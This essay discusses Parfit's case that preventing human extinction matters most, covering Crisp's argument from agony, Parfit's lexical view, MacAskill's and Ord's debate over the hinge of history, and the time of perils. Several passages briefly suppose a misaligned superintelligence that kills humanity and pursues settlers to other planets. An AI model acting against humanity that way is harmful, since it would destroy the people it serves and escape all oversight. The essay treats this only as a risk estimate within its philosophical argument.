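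Crisp's argument starts from one hour of severe torture by electric shock, which involves terror, humiliation and despair as well as pain. He thinks it is equally reasonable to believe that some amount of pleasure could make up for this hour and that no amount could. In his view, adding friendship, knowledge and great art would not change this. Since the future will contain billions of hours of agony, he thinks extinction by the asteroid might be better. Crisp grants that our descendants may enjoy goods we cannot imagine, but they may also suffer unimaginable evils, and he treats these possibilities as cancelling out.

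A well-known objection uses a series of hours that starts with pain from a hangnail and ends with torture, each hour only slightly worse than the one before. Some amount of pleasure can make up for the hangnail. If no amount can make up for torture, then somewhere in the series a tiny increase in pain must turn suffering that pleasure can outweigh into suffering that it can't. It is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

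Crisp replies, drawing on the philosopher James Griffin, that somewhere in the series the experience acquires the new quality of being agonising. He does not think we need to know where this happens. We may not know how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we know that a man with no hair is bald.

This shows that there can be clear cases on either side of a vague boundary. It does less to explain why crossing the boundary should matter so much, since losing one more hair makes little difference. But Parfit could not easily press this objection, because he believed that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though a similar series connects the two. If he could accept that gap between two kinds of good, he could not reject a gap between agony and good merely because of its structure, and would need to show that agony is different.

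Crisp adds that most of us have never experienced severe torture, and that even people who have known extreme pain may be unable to remember how bad it was. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a uterine tumour, reported that within hours of an attack she could no longer imagine the sensation. This is a good reason to distrust a comfortable person's optimism, but Crisp acknowledges that people in agony may also be unable to judge how good other lives are. He allows for an optimistic counterpart to his view, on which some experience is so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, though he finds this less plausible.

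However, Crisp's asteroid would kill animals as well as people. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human being would probably spare distantly related animals. Those animals would go on suffering, and no people would be left who might learn to help them. Someone who accepted Crisp's view of agony could therefore want humanity to survive, if people were likely to prevent more agony than they caused.

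Parfit's hope of preventing suffering also assumes that suffering is always bad in itself for the person who suffers. Nietzsche seems to deny this, but Parfit argues that the denial was not his real view. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, thinks that Parfit misreads him. On Janaway's reading, Nietzsche holds that people have reason to want suffering they can give meaning to by growing through it, so a life without any suffering would be diminished. If this view is right, our successors should not try to remove every hardship. It does not make torture less troubling, since it also leaves us reason not to want suffering that remains meaningless.

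### What kind of future is worth saving

A future could be better than nothing and still be a great disappointment. Parfit's Imprecise Lexical View, which Beard and Kaczmarek reconstruct from a 2016 paper and his drafts, gives great weight to this disappointment. Parfit held that every life worth living makes the world better, and that the value of adding such lives never diminishes. But he also held that many high-quality lives would be better than any number of lives that are much less good in certain ways. In this sense, the high-quality lives are *lexically* better. They contain what he called the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship, and bringing up children well.

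The view is "imprecise" because Parfit thought that there is often no exact truth about how much better one thing is than another. Five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. He used this idea to resist an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that compares three worlds:

| World | Population and quality of life |
|---|---|
| A | *N* people at level 100 |
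| Raised A Plus | *N* people at level 101, and a million times as many at level 95 |
| B | As many people as in Raised A Plus, all at level 99 |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, because *N* people live better than anyone in A and the rest live almost as well. B seems better than Raised A Plus, because it has more total well-being and shares it more equally. So B seems better than A, and repeating these steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than A. Parfit rejects the step from Raised A Plus to B. The best lives in B are slightly worse, and we have no scale for weighing this loss against the gains in total well-being and equality. He concludes that the two worlds are only "imprecisely equally good". He admits that this is hard to believe when the loss is so small, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder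 to believe.

Beard and Kaczmarek apply the view to Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars. Suppose that a war kills 99 per cent of people and destroys civilisation. The survivors live through a centuries-long winter in close-knit tribes, and their descendants live for millions of years in what the philosopher Tim Mulgan calls a "broken world", with lives that are only barely worth living. If humanity then died out, a huge amount of well-being would be lost. But on this view the war would be the greater loss, because no amount of well-being at that level could replace the best things in life. Parfit claimed the opposite, that the difference between this war and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and this war. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that survival matters mostly because it preserves the best things in life, and that we neglect the risk of losing them.

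Their conclusion assumes that life never recovers. If the survivors had a reasonable chance of rebuilding a civilisation, their extinction would destroy that chance, and with it perhaps most of the excellent lives that could ever exist. The example is also a little strange, because people in close-knit tribes might well have deep friendships and bring up their children well, and Parfit counts both among the best things in life. But it shows that, on his later view, the extra years and people that survival adds cannot by themselves explain why survival matters most.

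More recent work compares survival and quality directly. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, asks whether people who want to improve the long-term future should try to make survival more likely or to improve the futures in which we survive. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

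*S* × *F*,

where *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Suppose that *S* is 0.8 and that *F* is 0.1, with 1 standing for the best future we could achieve. Making survival certain would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.1, while doubling *F* would raise it to 0.16.

MacAskill thinks our situation is like this, because a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. In *Introducing Better Futures*, he argues that improving *F* has more at stake and is more neglected than work on survival, but is probably harder to do. He concludes that the two are of roughly similar priority. He uses "survival" broadly, so a world that had permanently lost nearly all its value, as the broken world might have, would not count as surviving even if people were still alive in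 it.

*Essays on Longtermism*, a collection published in August 2025, addresses related questions. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Mogensen prepared an abridged version of his work on population ethics for the same book, titled "Would a world without us be worse?"

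If the pessimists are right and *F* in the formula is negative, raising *S* would make things worse, so anyone who wants to protect humanity for the sake of its future has to care about *F* too. Parfit could reply that people who survive can improve a poor future later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But this reply assumes that later people will still be free to change course. The case for working on quality now is therefore strongest where today's decisions could leave later generations stuck with a bad or mediocre world.

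## Whether the next few centuries are decisive, and whether survival should come first

The third premise is that the next few centuries are decisive, and it explains the word "now". Parfit called the present period uniquely important at least three times in about thirty years.

In *Reasons and Persons* (p. 351), Parfit wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important, since "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history." In volume 2 of *On What Matters* (p. 616), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." His reason was that science and technology had made the world change faster than ever, and would soon let people remake their environment, themselves and their successors. He thought humanity would get through its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries.

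He made the third statement in June 2015, in a talk at the Oxford Union sponsored by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. By then he thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only we could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and we may be living in "the most critical part of the history of the ...".

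Parfit's 2015 statement gives a reason to think human survival matters more, but little reason to think it matters more now than at other times. If we are alone in the universe, extinction in the Stone Age would have been just as great a loss. Parfit therefore needed a further claim about how much danger humanity faces now to show that the present is special.

### Asteroids and other planets

MacAskill finds one argument for that claim, also in the Oxford Union talk. Parfit said human history might end soon in many ways, though probably not through nuclear war. His simplest example was a very large asteroid. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill everyone. Parfit therefore wanted people to settle other planets and then go further, which would make the situation "less critical".

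Asteroids are a poor reason to single out the next few centuries. MacAskill puts the annual risk of a major collision at about one in a hundred million, or one in a million per century. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and there are several ways to deflect one. Many mammal species survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, so people could probably survive a similar one. Over a billion years we should expect about ten such collisions, which is a good reason to settle elsewhere eventually but doesn't make it urgent.

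The dangers that people create seem much larger. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse. *The Precipice* attributes almost two-thirds of the risk to misaligned superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with ours. That is a risk of roughly one in ten, or a hundred thousand times MacAskill's figure for asteroids.

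Settling other planets would offer little protection against a superintelligence. Unlike an asteroid, which hits only one planet, a superintelligence that could kill everyone on Earth, and had reason to, could probably pursue people to a second one. MacAskill thinks this would be only a little harder for it than killing everyone on Earth. Settlers could also take a totalitarian government or a mistaken moral outlook with them. Settling farther away might help, but he thinks humanity may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

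### Long odds

MacAskill mainly argues against a more exact version of Parfit's claim. He defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. This depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential.

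MacAskill then asks whether people alive today are among the very most influential ever, out of an astronomical number. That would be a bolder claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill focuses on people alive today because he wants to know whether they should use their resources now or pass them on.

His first argument is about base rates. Before looking at any evidence, he says, we should reason as if we were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise this to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely if we are in that group than if we are not. A well-run medical trial whose result just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments that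 our time is special are informal, and few outside critics had examined them closely.

MacAskill also finds the claim suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we should doubt that they shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most important time ever, we are more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. People easily overrate their own times. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

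Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. Part of MacAskill's claim is that humanity will survive to have its vast future. If we knew that it would, preventing extinction would not be urgent, whereas Parfit's hinge is the time when preventing extinction is most urgent. Mogensen therefore considers a version on which only the *expected* number of people is vast. If *N* is the number of present and future people in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is then the average of 1/*N*. This differs from 1 divided by the average of *N*, because short futures have the most effect on the first figure and long futures on the second.

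In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone gives each of us about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people. MacAskill's figure for a future with a trillion trillion people was one in a million trillion. A chance of 1 in 77,000 is still small, mainly because few people in any generation can be in the top million. If we ask about whole generations, which is closer to what Parfit meant, a generation with a 10 per cent chance of being the last has at least a 10 per cent chance of being the most influential one left.

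Toby Ord objected to the starting assumption when MacAskill first put the argument online. He argued that early extinction rules out later extinction, so the chance that a given century is the decisive one should fall as we look further ahead. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries without such an event, and standard rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened give about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 for the next century. But population has grown, and by Ord's estimate about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If we count lives instead of years, the chance rises to about 5 or 2.5 per cent, and ordinary evidence could raise it above 10 per cent.

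MacAskill replies that Ord's method gives very different answers depending on which group of people we start with, and would have led us to conclude that the most influential people probably lived in the past. He adds that we would not reason this way about who is the funniest person ever. This comparison seems to miss Ord's point, because a very funny person does not prevent funnier people from being born later. MacAskill is right that Ord's numbers depend heavily on the starting point, but if reasonable starting points range from one in twenty to one in a hundred million, the base-rate argument cannot settle much by itself.

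### Growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument does not depend on a starting probability. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to improve the long-run future. This person believes that witches can summon storms, knows nothing about asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes, and thinks slavery is natural. They would have done better to pass their money on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true of people in 1920 and 1970, though less clearly. He argues that people have become more influential as scientific and moral knowledge has grown, so we should expect later people to be more influential than we are.

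He points out that this conflicts with Parfit's hope, in the last paragraph of *Reasons and Persons*, that ethics has only just begun. If later people will understand much better what is worth doing, some of our best efforts may be mistakes. But Parfit can accept this and still think survival comes first, because wiser people can exist only if we prevent extinction, and their knowledge will not help if the decisive event has already happened.

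Mogensen doubts the trend itself, because MacAskill mostly compares past people with us and says little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing is also unclear. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. And if investing has become more effective at the same rate as spending, the trend gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

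MacAskill grants that our time is unusual in two ways. First, humanity lives on one planet, so anyone's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in an interstellar civilisation, and people can communicate almost instantly. Second, economic growth is extraordinarily fast. If the world economy grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's entire world output. Growth must therefore slow, and the inventions that decide the future are more likely to come while it is fast. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. This is fairly close to Parfit's "next few centuries", and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether *we* are those people.

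### What AI changed

MacAskill has since moved closer to saying that we are. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. His earlier scepticism had relied on broad historical patterns. In his informal judgement, people who reasoned instead from the causes of particular changes had made better predictions about the coronavirus, vaccines, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, do not share many of his new views.

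He also gave a reason for singling out the next five to ten years. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so AI should progress unusually fast while that growth lasts. This reason points to the current decade, whereas his earlier argument from economic growth pointed only to some century in the next few thousand years. It is good evidence, but it is hard to see how such evidence could be ten million times more likely if the hinge claim is true than if it is false. If it justifies his change of mind, the original odds against the claim were probably too high, as Ord had argued.

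More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is helping with research.

Fast technological progress could make the next few centuries decisive even if humanity survives them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that matter morally. Human history could continue even if people handled any of these badly. So this argument may support Parfit's claim that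 we live at the hinge of history better than it supports his conclusion that avoiding the end of human history matters most.

### Whether the danger will pass

Parfit also assumed that the danger would end. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If catastrophe is likely in every century, surviving this one gains us little, because a later catastrophe will probably end human history soon afterwards. The "time of perils" is the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for a dangerous period that a civilisation may pass through safely.

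A simple model shows how much depends on whether the risk falls. Suppose every century we survive is equally valuable and we could remove all of this century's risk.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we do nothing | Expected centuries if we remove this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
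| 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,333 | 10,000 | 1,667 |

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, eliminating it for this century adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, however high or low the risk is. The gain is enormous only if the risk later becomes very low, and does so fairly soon. If the risk fell from one in six to one in 10,000 after this century, the gain would be about 1,667 centuries, but if it fell only after ten centuries, the gain would be about 324. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about one in 14 million per century. Matthew Rendall observes in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that reducing one danger would not be enough, because the others would remain.

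Ord agrees that humanity cannot survive many centuries at the present level of risk. He thinks people must lower the risk and then keep it low, by managing dangerous technologies and committing to govern them well. The risk was certainly low in the past. If natural dangers had posed even a 1 per cent risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. But people were safe from themselves then because they lacked the power to destroy everyone. They now have that power and are unlikely to lose it.

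One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that constant risk is a strange assumption if the population keeps growing, since 10<sup>20</sup> people should be harder to kill than 10<sup>10</sup>. This is persuasive for plagues and asteroids, but less so for a superintelligence that spreads as widely as people do. Another reply is that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity on several planets could, if it shared our aims, protect us from most other dangers. Thorstad sets such arguments aside to discuss the rest. Arguments of this kind may be the best reason to expect the risk to fall steeply, but they would make Parfit's third premise depend on people building such an AI safely and on the AI continuing to protect them.

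Spreading through space, which Parfit saw as a way out of the critical period, may even be one of the period's dangers. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that we might want to delay widespread settlement to keep our options open. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and how people first divide them could shape the future for a very long time, which could make settlement one of the period's most critical decisions. A country or company that claimed enough of these resources could outgrow all its rivals without fighting.

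### Survival or poverty

In *The Hinge of History*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2021) accepts that the next few centuries may be decisive, as Parfit claimed. But he warns that if nothing matters as much as survival, present problems can seem almost insignificant, and people can justify almost anything that makes survival more likely. Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise people in his name, yet Lenin and Stalin used his vision of communism to justify their crimes.

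Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future if we are at the hinge of history, and will still have been good if we are not.

Helping the poor is good either way, but it would be a coincidence if it were also among the best ways to prevent extinction. Education, for example, would enable more people to guard against an engineered pandemic, but also to start one. Some readers made a similar objection, and one added that people could misuse any moral view that ranks some problems above others. A critic could have used the same argument against Singer's own work on the suffering of billions of farm animals. The warning still has some force against Parfit, because in a simple calculation the prospect of a billion years of good lives could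 outweigh almost any sacrifice today. But Parfit did not think we must always do what makes the outcome best, as his remarks on saving the dying Jack suggest.

The Prindle Institute's *Living in the Hinge of History* defends a more modest version of Singer's view. It argues that only so much work on AI or biotechnology safety can be productive, and that many people don't have the talents for it, so the best thing they can do for the future may be to improve the world today. This seems right for many people, and it is compatible with Parfit's claim. Survival could matter most overall even if the next thousand pounds would do more good for people going blind, because that money might barely change the risk. David Thorstad, who doubts that the risk will fall, draws a stronger conclusion. In Into AI Safety's interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025,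 he said he wanted people to spend more time and money on the world's most pressing problems today.

Parfit's view about ownership also limits what "most" can mean. If the poorest have a stronger moral claim than we do to a tenth of our income, the greater importance of survival does not by itself entitle us to spend that tenth on preventing extinction. On this reading, survival would come first in how people use the rest of their money and in what governments and researchers do, but we would still owe the tenth to the poor.

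### Spending now or saving for later

Someone who puts survival first still has to decide when to act. MacAskill calculates that at a real return of 5 per cent a year, money invested for 200 years would grow about 17,000-fold. The future may last for billions of years, so waiting two centuries would lose very little of it. He therefore argues that people who want to improve the long-run future should generally invest, unless the present is exceptionally influential.

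Humanity might go extinct before the fund pays out, but that risk alone does not defeat this argument. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 69 per cent chance of lasting two more centuries, which reduces the expected return from about 17,000-fold to about 12,000-fold. So if a pound's value depends only on what it can buy, a pound spent now would have to do about 12,000 times as much good as a pound spent later to justify not waiting.

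That bar is too high if what matters is a donor's share of the world's wealth. MacAskill notes that if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund would be only about seven times as large relative to the world economy after 200 years. With the same allowance for extinction, spending now would have to be about five times as effective as spending later. Such a difference is much easier to believe in a period when people may be building the first superintelligence, since money that arrives in the 2220s cannot make a machine built in the 2030s safer.

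Parfit's wording does not settle the question, because even a 200-year fund would pay out within his "next few centuries". The case for acting now depends on a narrower claim, which MacAskill once rejected, that the next few years or decades are especially influential. His recent work suggests he now takes this claim seriously. Most of the articles Forethought lists for him in 2026 are about the transition to advanced AI, including one on a global convention to govern it.
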